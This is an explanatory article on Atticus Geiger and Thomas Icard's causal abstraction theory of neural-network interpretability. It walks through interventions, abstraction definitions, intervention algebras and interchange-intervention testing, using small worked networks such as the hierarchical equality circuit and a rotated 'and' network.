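# Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard on causal abstraction as a theory of interpretability

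## What question did Geiger and Icard set out to answer, and what did they draw on?

Atticus Geiger, a linguist by training, and Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford University, have developed a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm accurately describes what happens inside a neural network. A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of small units, or neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines its behaviour by adjusting the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, until the outputs are good enough. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work backwards from the trained weights, of which a large model has billions, to an algorithm that a person can follow. Geiger and Icard ask what would make such a finding correct, and they base their answer on causal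 abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model of a system and a simpler one. Duligur Ibeling, a computer scientist who works on the logic of causal reasoning, had joined them by 2024.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a neural network. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the value of every neuron, change any one of them and watch what happens to the output. But an explanation made of weights and vectors gives people no grasp of the principles behind the network's behaviour. It is often easy to write a short algorithm for the same task in concepts that people do understand, though the algorithm may have nothing to do with how the network works. Geiger and his colleagues call that kind of explanation a "just-so" story. They therefore ask under what conditions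 a transparent algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of the network's opaque details.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard pose the same problem as a thought experiment about brains. Suppose neuroscientists could record every neuron at any resolution and alter it at will. Many writers since the 1970s have argued that they would still be a long way from explaining thought. Researchers who study artificial networks are in that position, or close to it, since only the available computing power limits what they can measure and change. Geiger, Harding and Icard also expect more from the theory here than in the study of weather or economies because experimenters can directly test claims about a network's insides.

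### The people and the papers

Geiger studied at Stanford from 2015, taking a bachelor's degree in Symbolic Systems and a master's in computer science before starting a doctorate in linguistics in September 2019, according to Geiger's CV. The first paper in this line of work, by Geiger, Kyle Richardson and the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, appeared in 2020. Icard joined for *Causal abstractions of neural networks* (2021), by Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts. Geiger and colleagues credit these two papers with the interchange intervention, which sets part of a model to the value it would have had on a different input. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger described a method in which researchers state a hypothesis about how the network solves a task, match the hypothesis's variables to places in the network, make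 the same intervention in both, and check whether they still behave alike.

In January 2023 Geiger, Potts and Icard posted a preprint that set out the theory in general form. By July 2024 it had a new title and Ibeling had joined as an author. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in May 2025, at 64 pages and with eleven authors. In the doctoral thesis *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, supervised by Icard and Potts, Geiger (2023) argued that causal abstraction supplies the mathematics for explaining AI models. Geiger used it both to analyse finished networks, by intervening on them to check a proposed description, and to train networks, by using similar interventions to push them towards a desired structure.

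Geiger and Icard presented the philosophical side of the project in a 2025 paper with Jacqueline Harding, one of Icard's doctoral students. The paper proposes causal abstraction as an account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Its authors are listed alphabetically, but Icard led the writing, according to a note at the end. He had already lectured on the subject in Pittsburgh in April 2024, under the title "Causal Abstraction and Computational Explanation" (announced on the PhilPhys mailing list).

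Since October 2023 Geiger has run the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Pr(Ai)²R), a remote non-profit that began with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Geiger's website still listed that post in January 2026. Icard holds a chair in philosophy at Stanford, with a courtesy appointment in computer science, and is spending 2026–27 at the interpretability company Goodfire. Ibeling finished a computer science doctorate in 2024 and then became a postdoc under Icard, according to Stanford's profile of Icard.

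### A causal model and one intervention on it

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that fixes its value from the values of other variables. Geiger and Icard call that function the variable's mechanism. Their favourite example is the hierarchical equality task, in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. A pair of squares and a pair of circles get a yes. A square with a circle, next to a star with a triangle, also gets a yes. Two squares next to a star and a triangle get a no.

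The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983 as a test of abstract thought, because it involves a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that humans and chimpanzees pass and that pigeons have not. Some psychologists concluded that only a system that manipulates symbols could do the task in a general way. Neural networks turned out to be able to do it too, which left open whether they had learned the symbolic procedure or something else.

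The procedure is a circuit of three gates, each of which tests whether two values are equal. Let the four objects be the variables A1 to A4, each with value 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. C, the output, is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so one can solve the model by running it forward from the inputs. The functions also determine the arrows of the model's diagram, so the diagram need not be drawn first. For example, there is an arrow from A4 to B2 because, for some setting of the other variables, changing A4 changes B2.

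A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with fixed values and leaves all the others as they were. Take the input 1, 1, 0, 1 and hold B2 at 1:

| Variable | Mechanism | Ordinary run | Run with B2 held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | the input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| B1 | 1 if A1 = A2, else 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 1 if A3 = A4, else 0 | 0 | 1 (held) |
| C | 1 if B1 = B2, else 0 | 0 | 1 |

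The last two objects still differ, but the rest of the circuit now runs as if they matched, and the answer flips. While B2 is held at 1, changing A3 or A4 has no effect. Strictly speaking, feeding in an input is also a hard intervention, because the input variables have constant mechanisms, 0 by default, and choosing an input overwrites those constants.

Checking outputs can't always show which algorithm a circuit is running. With two possible values per object, C is 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1. A second circuit that compares A1 with A3, and A2 with A4, therefore gives the same output on all sixteen inputs, even though only the original circuit checks whether the first two objects match. An intervention can distinguish them. When the first gate is held at 1, the output depends on A3 and A4 in the original circuit, but on A2 and A4 in the second. Testing with three shapes,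 the number Geiger and colleagues use in their version, would also distinguish these circuits, because they disagree on some inputs, such as triangle, square, triangle, pentagon. But nobody can try every input to a language model, and two different algorithms can agree on every possible input.

### What counts as explaining

The idea that an explanation should stand up to interventions comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the standard statement of interventionism. For Woodward, to explain an outcome is to find what made a difference to it. A good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and it shows, at least in principle, how to bring about a different result. For example, the circuit output 0 on 1, 1, 0, 1 because the second pair differed. If B1 had been 1, the output would have been 1, but changing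 A1 and A2 both to 0 would have made no difference.

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this view without defending it, and they also assume that explaining something by a computation is a way of explaining it causally. They acknowledge that some philosophers of computation, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject the second assumption. Their account depends heavily on it. Someone who thinks that a computation must be about something, as well as being a pattern of cause and effect, will find the account incomplete even if the mathematics works.

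Woodward's standard for explanations does not settle how much detail an explanation of a network should have, so Geiger and colleagues turn to David Marr, a vision scientist. In 1982 Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability at the middle level. The level below covers weights and activation functions, which correspond to the biochemistry of a brain, and the level above covers only the relation of input to output, which corresponds to observable behaviour.

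Marr's three levels fit the theory only loosely, though, because a causal model can be as coarse or as fine as its maker likes. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of training networks. The term covers many procedures, including Adam, which specifies a particular schedule of updates. A software implementation must also set a learning rate. All of these are algorithms, so a useful theory has to relate descriptions at any two levels of detail, not just the top and bottom ones.

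### Programs as causal models

A circuit is practically a causal model already, but a program is less obviously one because its instructions run in order and may read a variable before writing to it. In *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), Icard worked out what it would mean to intervene on a program. He took programs to be Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, with a tape set aside for variables. To hold some variables fixed, one adds instructions at the beginning that set them to the chosen values, and a check before every later instruction. If the instruction would alter a held variable, the machine leaves the value alone but otherwise carries on as it would have done.

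Icard then borrowed Woodward's definition of a direct cause, on which X directly causes Y if intervening to change X can change Y while interventions hold every other variable fixed. This definition gives every program a causal graph. Icard proved that programs can realise any graph whose arrows a computer could list one after another, and that no general procedure can decide whether one variable directly causes another.

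But programs do not always behave like systems of equations. In Icard's example, Bea and Cam would each help Alf, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. When Alf gets into trouble, both look, see nobody on the way, and set out. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is already going, Cam stays at home. No system of equations can produce both results. If setting A (Alf is in trouble) to 1 makes B (Bea goes) and C (Cam goes) both 1, then setting both A and B to 1 must still make C 1, because the same solution still satisfies the equations. The program can produce both results because it reads B before it writes B, so holding B at 1 from the start changes the steps that would have set C to 1. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018), Ibeling and Icard studied the logic of unrestricted programs and found it much weaker than the usual logics of causation.

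A year later Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, found restrictions on programs that close the gap. The program must write each variable at most once. It must give every variable a value under every intervention that a computer can carry out. Holding a variable at the value it was going to take anyway must change nothing, which rules out the program about Bea and Cam. The variables must also have a computable time order in which causes come before effects. Every program that meets these conditions has a set of computable equations that yields the same values under every such intervention, and the converse also holds. Equations can be turned into a program that computes each variable in turn, first working out any earlier variables it needs. In the other direction, one finds the function for X by running the program with all the other variables held at given values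 and reading off what it writes for X. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020), a follow-up, extends the equivalence to programs that use random bits.

Ibeling and Icard list feedforward neural networks, in which numbers pass in one direction from input to output, among the programs that qualify. These networks translate directly. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is the calculation that the weights define. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand for the equality task, one neuron's mechanism is max(0, x1 − x2), where x1 and x2 are the first two inputs. Holding that neuron at some number is the same operation as holding B2 at 1. The hypothesis and the network are then the same kind of object, so one can check whether they respond alike to matching interventions.

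The 2019 theorem matters for ordinary programs with loops and no fixed number of variables. It isn't needed for a circuit or a feedforward network, because the equations can be read directly. Even with the theorem, someone has to decide what a program's variables are and what it means to hold one fixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this. They think anyone who offers a computational explanation has already chosen a causal reading of the computation, if only implicitly.

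### Influences on record and influences by inference

Icard supervised Geiger's thesis and co-supervised Ibeling's, *Probabilistic causal logics* (2024), with Clark Barrett. ML Anthology lists six papers by Ibeling from 2018 to 2025, and Icard co-authored all of them. In 2017 Icard applied Woodward's test for direct causation to programs. The 2025 journal article uses the same test to define when one variable is a parent of another, again citing Woodward. The philosophy paper cites the 2017 and 2019 work for the correspondence between programs and causal models.

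The dates are consistent with the work on programs having led to the work on networks, but this link is an inference. The 2020 paper was written without Icard, which counts against the simple story that the adviser handed the idea down to the student.

Geiger and Icard draw much of their material from outside Stanford, including Woodward's philosophy, Marr's levels and the modern mathematics of interventions, for which they cite Judea Pearl. They also cite work by Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona on grouping fine-grained variables into coarse ones. Eberhardt is a philosopher at Caltech, where Icard once held a visiting post, according to Stanford Law School's biography of Icard, but any link between that visit and the theory is a guess. They credit Paul Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (2019) with the central notion, a precise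 relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one.

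## When is one causal model an abstraction of another?

Rubenstein and colleagues called their relation an exact transformation. It consists of a map τ, which turns every state of the low-level model (a value for each of its variables) into a state of the high-level model, and a map ω, which turns interventions on the low-level model into interventions on the high-level one. The pair is an exact transformation if intervening on the low-level model and translating the outcome with τ gives the same result as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out on the high-level model.

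These models contain chance, so the results to compare are probability distributions. Write P_L[i] for the distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and P_H[j] for the distribution over high-level states after intervention j. Each model also comes with a list of allowed interventions, the ones the modeller cares about. For every allowed low-level intervention i, it must be true that

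P_H[ω(i)] = τ(P_L[i])

Applying τ to a distribution means adding up the probabilities of the low-level states that τ sends to the same high-level state. The map ω must also reach every allowed high-level intervention and preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention sets everything another sets and more, the translation of the first must include the translation of the second.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the equation with an election in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018, in print 2019). Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. The high-level model groups the voters into three blocs of 33 whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. It keeps only the number of yes votes in each bloc and replaces the overall total with the winner. Airing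 an advertisement in the low-level model and then adding up the votes gives the same probabilities as airing it in the high-level model. Interventions are allowed only on the advertisements. This restriction matters because forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart in a model that records votes only as bloc totals.

### How Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition

Beckers and Halpern objected that the equation can hold between unrelated models, such as one of a thermostat and one of an election. Suppose the only intervention allowed on either model is doing nothing, and each model puts all its probability on one set of background conditions, so that each has a single outcome. The equation then holds if τ maps every state of the thermostat to the election's one outcome. It also holds in the other direction if every state of the election is mapped to the thermostat's one outcome.

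They blamed the choice of probabilities and proposed the uniform transformation, in which the same τ and ω must work for every low-level distribution. For each one there must be some high-level distribution that makes the equation true. They proved that this amounts to a condition without any probabilities in it. Call a setting u of the background variables a context, and write L[u, i] for the state that the low-level model reaches in context u under intervention i. There must be a map τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts such that, for every u and every allowed i,

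τ(L[u, i]) = H[τ_U(u), ω(i)]

Beckers and Halpern add that neither of their two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other, which seems to be a mistake. τ sends every thermostat state to the same election outcome, so whatever the thermostat does, one can put all the election's probability on the context that produces that outcome. Uniformity does exclude matches that depend on giving zero probability to the cases where two models differ, but it takes a later requirement to exclude this pair.

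Their next counterexample concerns ω. Both models have two variables, a switch and a lamp, each with value 0 or 1. In the first model the switch controls the lamp, and in the second the two are independent. τ leaves every state as it is. The first model allows interventions only on the switch, and the second allows only interventions that set the switch and lamp to the same value. ω translates "set the switch to 1" as "set the switch and the lamp to 1", so both models end up with both variables at 1. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link.

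Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. To translate a low-level intervention, they take all the low-level states that agree with it and translate each one with τ. If the resulting set is exactly the set of high-level states that agree with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no translation. In the example of the switch and the lamp, "set the switch to 1" now translates as itself, and the two models no longer match.

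Uniform transformations still allow a "high-level" model to be richer than the low-level one. We can add to any model a master variable that influences every other variable. When it is 1, the old equations hold, and when it is 0, the other variables behave in some arbitrary way. If τ simply adds "master variable = 1" to every state, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though its behaviour when the master variable is 0 corresponds to nothing in the original. To fix this, Beckers and Halpern require τ to be surjective, meaning that every high-level state is the translation of some low-level state. This also rules out the thermostat and election examples. They call the high-level model an abstraction when τ is surjective, τ determines ω, and a surjective map of contexts makes the equation hold.

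An abstraction lets the modeller choose which interventions to consider, but a strong abstraction does not. The equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation, and every high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a physical object. The low-level model describes its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model describes its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass translates as doing nothing, because any pair of energies can still be reached with some velocity and height. But changing the mass of an object at a given height and speed changes both energies. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, though it is an ordinary one if the modeller only allows interventions that set all three low-level quantities or none.

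Constructive abstraction is stricter still. The low-level variables must divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group to ignore, which may be empty. The value of each high-level variable may depend only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful kind of abstraction in practice.

They also conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. One of their examples makes this plausible. Let Y1 be 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and let Y2 be 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, but the abstraction isn't strong because X3 contributes to both high-level variables. Holding X3 at 0 translates as doing nothing at the high level, yet it can change both Y1 and Y2.

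In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, to offer counterexamples to the conjecture. Their simplest example doesn't refute it. Two numerical variables carry two concepts along tilted axes, so each concept is a mixture of both variables. No grouping of the variables separates the concepts, so the abstraction isn't constructive. But it isn't strong in Beckers and Halpern's sense either, because fixing one concept has no counterpart among the low-level interventions. Fixing a concept confines the two variables to a slanted line, whereas a hard intervention can only confine them to a horizontal line, a vertical line or a point. Lorenz and Tull (2026), who work with similar tools, write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that Englberger and Dhami's general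 definition needs a correction. Once corrected, it describes something stronger than constructive abstraction, in which the individual mechanisms must match too.

### What Geiger and Icard changed

Geiger and colleagues start from the groups. A variable alignment gives each high-level variable X a group of low-level variables, Π_X, and a map π_X from the values of that group to the values of X. Some low-level variables may be left over. These maps determine τ, which translates each group separately and puts the results together, and τ determines ω by Beckers and Halpern's rule. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model L if τ and ω form an exact transformation. In symbols,

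τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a translation. L_i is the low-level model after the intervention, and Solve picks out the states that satisfy all of a model's equations.

This definition doesn't use probabilities, which Beckers and Halpern had already dropped from their notion of abstraction. Geiger and colleagues also do without separate contexts, because they treat giving a network an input as an intervention.

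A more important difference is that Beckers and Halpern require each π_X to cover every value of its group, while Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps. A neuron can take any real number as its value, and most combinations of values never occur when a network runs, so Geiger and colleagues let the maps leave some combinations untranslated. But if an intervention leads the network into a state that τ does not cover, they count the equation as false.

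Geiger and colleagues also allow cycles, because merging variables can create them. If A affects B and B affects C, merging A with C produces a cycle. Beckers and Halpern had said that their results extend to cyclic models whose equations have exactly one solution. For Geiger and colleagues, Solve gives a set of solutions that may be empty or have several members, and the two models' sets must match. Their example is bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. They write it as an acyclic model with infinitely many variables. Ignoring the swaps and merging the successive passes turns it into a cyclic model, and any sorted list satisfies that model's equations.

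### A small network and the equality circuit

The small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand shows that the equality circuit can be a constructive abstraction of a neural network. The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two rows of four hidden neurons and one output. The first row compares the inputs within each pair:

- H1 = max(0, X1 − X2) and H2 = max(0, X2 − X1)
- H3 = max(0, X3 − X4) and H4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

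Let p be H1 + H2 and q be H3 + H4. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, p is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same job for the last two. The four neurons in the second row compute max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output neuron adds these up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and replaces any negative result with 0, so

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

If p and q are equal, Y is 0. If one is 0 and the other is 1, Y is 0.01. An output of 0 therefore means "same" and a positive output means "different".

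In the variable alignment, each input Xk corresponds to Ak in the circuit. The pair H1, H2 corresponds to B1, which is 1 if the two neurons have equal values and 0 if not. The pair H3, H4 corresponds to B2 in the same way. Y corresponds to C, which is 1 if Y is at most 0. The second row corresponds to nothing. To test one intervention, give both models the input 0, 0, 0, 1 and then hold the first hidden pair at (0, 1), which translates as holding B1 at 0:

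| Network | Ordinary run | H1, H2 held at 0, 1 | Circuit | Ordinary run | B1 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 to X4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | A1 to A4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| H1, H2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 (held) | B1 | 1 | 0 (held) |
| H3, H4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | B2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second row | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | none | | |
| Y | 0.01 | 0 | C | 0 | 1 |

Both answers change from "different" to "same". We don't have to test the other interventions on the hidden pairs separately, because everything after the first row depends only on p and q. These can each be 0 or 1, and the circuit gives the right answer for all four combinations.

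The example also shows why the maps have to be partial: the variable alignment works only if it leaves H1 = H2 = 1 untranslated. No input of 0s and 1s produces these values, but an intervention could set them. The rule for B1 would then count the two equal values as a match, but p would be 2. With a matching second pair, Y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different", while the circuit would output "same".

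### Three operations that make up an abstraction

Geiger and colleagues show that one can break any variable alignment down into three operations. The first, marginalisation, removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. In the small network, it removes the second row, so the output depends directly on the first row through the formula for Y.

They connect this step with stability, an idea from Woodward and the philosopher David Lewis. A causal relation is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. Geiger and colleagues say that their definition of marginalisation essentially guarantees perfect stability, but this depends on which interventions one tests. If someone holds the first neuron of the second row at 5, the network answers "different" on every input of 0s and 1s. Beckers and Halpern's rule translates this intervention as doing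 nothing, as it did with setting the mass, so if the intervention counted, the circuit would not be an abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid the problem by testing only interventions on whole groups that belong to high-level variables. The circuit's account is therefore stable under changes to the inputs and to those groups, but not under changes to the neurons it leaves out.

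The second operation, variable merge, turns each group into a single variable, so H1 and H2 become one variable whose values are pairs of numbers. Value merge then combines some values. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become 0, and (0, 0) becomes 1. The output 0.01 becomes 0 and the output 0 becomes 1, leaving the equality circuit.

Value merge corresponds to Stephen Yablo's idea in philosophy that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, because it suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. In the network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are like crimson and scarlet, because the output depends on whether the first two inputs differ but not on which is larger.

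Constructive abstraction prevents too much merging. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model in which X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If we merge the two values of X but keep 2 and 3 separate as values of Y, then setting X to 0 and setting it to 1 become the same high-level intervention but produce different values of Y, so no high-level mechanism can match both. But the definition allows too little merging, because every model is a constructive abstraction of itself. A description can therefore pass the test while naming needlessly specific causes, such as crimson instead of red.

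### Merged treatments and potential outcomes

Careless merging can also produce causal claims that no set of mechanisms could satisfy. Ibeling and Icard (2023) use this fact in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* to relate two traditions in the study of causation. The structural tradition, associated with Judea Pearl, derives the effects of interventions from mechanisms, as the models discussed so far do. Models in the potential-outcomes tradition, associated with Donald Rubin, directly list what would happen to each individual under various treatments and need not contain mechanisms.

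Every structural model obeys two rules, composition and reversibility. Under composition, holding a variable at the value it would take anyway changes nothing else. The program about Bea and Cam broke this rule. Under reversibility, if holding a variable Z at z makes another variable Y equal y, and holding Y at y makes Z equal z, then Y must also equal y when neither is held. Ibeling and Icard prove that a structural model can represent a potential-outcomes model exactly when all the outcomes missing from the potential-outcomes model's list can be filled in without breaking either rule.

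They give a small example of a model that fails this test, which can be told as a story about aspirin. Let X be 0 for no aspirin, 1 for a small dose and 2 for a large dose, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Left alone, a patient takes the small dose and recovers. Forced to take the large dose, the patient does not recover. If something else prevents recovery, the patient still takes the small dose. Ordinary mechanisms can produce all of this. Now merge the two doses into one value, "aspirin". The patient takes aspirin and recovers, but forcing the patient to take aspirin prevents recovery. This violates both composition and reversibility, so no structural model can represent the merged version.

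Ibeling and Icard prove that every potential-outcomes model is a constructive abstraction of some potential-outcomes model that a structural model can represent. So however badly a model breaks the rules, it abstracts a more detailed model that mechanisms could produce. They suggest, more tentatively, that when the rules seem to fail in practice, it is because the model leaves out causally relevant detail.

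The construction relies on being able to leave outcomes off the list. In the aspirin example, the detailed model omits the outcome of forcing the patient to take the small dose. If that outcome were listed, it would have to be recovery, and merging the doses would give two contradictory results for "aspirin". Statisticians usually exclude such cases by assuming that a treatment has no hidden versions with different outcomes, which is one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption. Ibeling and Icard point out that this is the same condition that makes it safe to merge the versions into a single value.

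## How does the theory handle concepts spread across many neurons?

Constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues call this a shortcoming of the earlier theory, because they think trained networks typically store concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. Paul Smolensky and other researchers who modeled the mind with neural networks held in 1986 that one neuron can help represent several concepts. Such neurons are now called polysemantic.

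A tiny network that computes "and" shows the difficulty. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

- N1 = cos 20° · X1 + sin 20° · X2
- N2 = cos 20° · X2 − sin 20° · X1

The output Z is 1 if 1.28 · N1 + 0.60 · N2 equals 2, and 0 otherwise. (The exact weights are cos 20° + sin 20° and cos 20° − sin 20°.) The weighted sum equals X1 + X2, so the network is right on all four inputs. Together the neurons encode both inputs, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two. The obvious high-level model copies each input into its own variable and outputs 1 if both copies are 1, but neither neuron holds just one of those copies.

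### Edits that reuse the old mechanisms

Suppose we want to set the stored second input to 1 and leave the stored first input alone. Both neurons have to change, and their new values depend on what they would otherwise have been. A hard intervention discards that information. A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a different function, which may still depend on other variables. An interventional goes further and turns the old mechanisms into new ones.

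Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference between hard interventions, soft interventions and interventionals with a digit X and a variable Y that is true if X is greater than 5. Fixing Y at true is a hard intervention. Making Y true if X is at most 5 is a soft intervention. Negating whatever Y's mechanism would have produced is an interventional. The soft intervention and the interventional have the same effect on this model when applied once. Repeating the soft intervention changes nothing further, while a second negation cancels the first.

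A soft intervention can reproduce the result of any single edit to a known model, since we can write out the new mechanisms. The difference matters when we combine edits. Suppose one soft intervention sets the stored first input of the "and" network to 1, and another sets the stored second input to 1. Each replaces the mechanisms of both neurons, so the later one overwrites the earlier. The corresponding interventionals preserve each other's effects.

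### Which edits behave like hard interventions?

Interventionals include every function that turns one causal model into another with the same variables, so in general they obey almost no rules. One example makes X equal to 6 if Y is true and 0 if not, and also negates Y's mechanism. Applying it once produces equations with no solution, and applying it again produces equations with two solutions.

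Geiger and colleagues therefore pick out the sets of operations that combine by the same laws as hard interventions, and call these sets intervention algebras. Under these laws, the order of two interventions doesn't matter if they target different variables, but if they target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one.

According to the paper's representation theorem, these two laws capture the whole structure of hard interventions. If any collection of basic operations is divided into classes, and two sequences of operations count as equal when the laws turn one into the other, the result has the same structure as the hard interventions on some causal model. The classes are the model's variables, and the operations in each class are that variable's values.

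The proof reduces every sequence to a normal form, which keeps only the last operation from each class and puts the remaining operations in a fixed order. For instance, "set B2 to 1, set B1 to 0, set B2 to 0" becomes "set B1 to 0, set B2 to 0". Two sequences are equal exactly when their normal forms match. A normal form has at most one operation from each class, just as a hard intervention gives each variable at most one fixed value. A second theorem shows that soft interventions on single variables also form an intervention algebra.

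Some genuine interventionals also pass. Suppose a mechanism would have produced 472. Fixing the tens digit at 0 gives 402, and then fixing the units digit at 5 gives 405. The order of these two steps doesn't matter. Fixing the tens digit at 0 and then at 9 gives 492, the same as fixing it at 9 alone. These operations depend on the old mechanism for the remaining digits, but they combine like hard interventions on a model with a separate variable for each digit.

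Flipping a bit violates the second law, under which flipping twice should be the same as flipping once. If X is 0 or 1 and the operation replaces it with 1 − X, a second flip restores the original value.

### Translating the network

A translation redescribes a model in new variables without losing information. Let τ be a one-to-one map from the old states to the new ones, and let F be the function that applies all the old mechanisms to a state at once. The corresponding function for the new mechanisms is F* = τFτ⁻¹, which translates a new state back to the old variables, applies F and translates the result forward.

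Holding some of the new variables fixed corresponds to an interventional on the old model: apply F, translate, overwrite the chosen new variables, and translate back. If "fix" stands for the overwriting, a state v solves the edited old model when

v = τ⁻¹(fix(τ(F(v))))

Applying τ to both sides gives

τ(v) = fix(F*(τ(v)))

This is the condition for τ(v) to solve the new model with the same variables held fixed. The steps also work in reverse, so the solutions match one for one, and every translation is an exact transformation. That holds for any network and any one-to-one map, so the theorem gives no evidence about how a particular network works. The next claim, that some algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated network, can be false. Translation followed by constructive abstraction is called abstraction-under-translation.

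For the "and" network, the translation turns the axes back by 20 degrees. The new variables are U1 = cos 20° · N1 − sin 20° · N2 and U2 = sin 20° · N1 + cos 20° · N2, which equal X1 and X2 in an ordinary run. To test the two descriptions, run the network on the base input (1, 0), but take one hidden value from a run on the source input (1, 1):

| Run | N1 | N2 | U1 | U2 | Weighted sum | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
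| Base (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Base, with N2 from the source | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Base, with U2 from the source | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts an output of 1, because the copy of the second input changes from 0 to 1. Swapping the raw neuron N2 fails because it also lowers the stored first input to 0.68. Matching N1 to the second input instead also fails, since swapping N1 gives a sum of about 1.44. Swapping U2 changes only the second input, and the output becomes 1 as predicted.

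Geiger and colleagues use this to define modular features, the units into which one might divide a network. These are variables that a translation makes available and that form an intervention algebra. Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, that rotations and other linear maps are enough to find these features. Geiger and colleagues think this may be too restrictive, because "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks have features that are not linearly accessible. They leave the choice of translation open, although a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit the network.

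### Testing by swapping values

The swaps in the table are interchange interventions. An experimenter runs the network on a source input, records some of its internal values, then runs it on a base input with those values substituted in. The experimenter does the same with the matching variable in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. In the distributed form, used for U2, the experimenter translates the network's state into new variables, swaps values there, and translates the result back.

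The earlier test of the small equality network was also an interchange intervention, since 0 and 1 are the values that H1 and H2 take on any input beginning 0, 1. The awkward setting H1 = H2 = 1 never comes up, because no input produces it. Researchers also don't have to specify in advance what each neuron value means, because the values recorded on an input translate to whatever value the high-level variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same neuron values but different high-level values, the variable alignment has already failed.

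Geiger and colleagues built a second network by hand for the three-shape version of the equality task, tested it exhaustively, and found that it matched the algorithm in every case. Four objects with three possible shapes give 81 inputs. There are 81², or 6,561, interventions that use one source and fix one of the algorithm's two intermediate variables, and 81³, or 531,441, that use two sources and fix both.

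Trained networks rarely do so well, so the usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the outputs agree. With N inputs and k sources,

accuracy = (1 / N^(k+1)) · Σ [network output = algorithm output]

The sum covers every choice of one base and k sources, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When the base and all the sources are the same input, the result is ordinary accuracy.

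A high score can mean little without a baseline. In the "and" network there are sixteen pairs of base and source. If we match raw neuron N2 to the copy of the second input, the network and the algorithm give the same output on thirteen of them, or 81%, but a network that always output 0 would agree with the algorithm on twelve.

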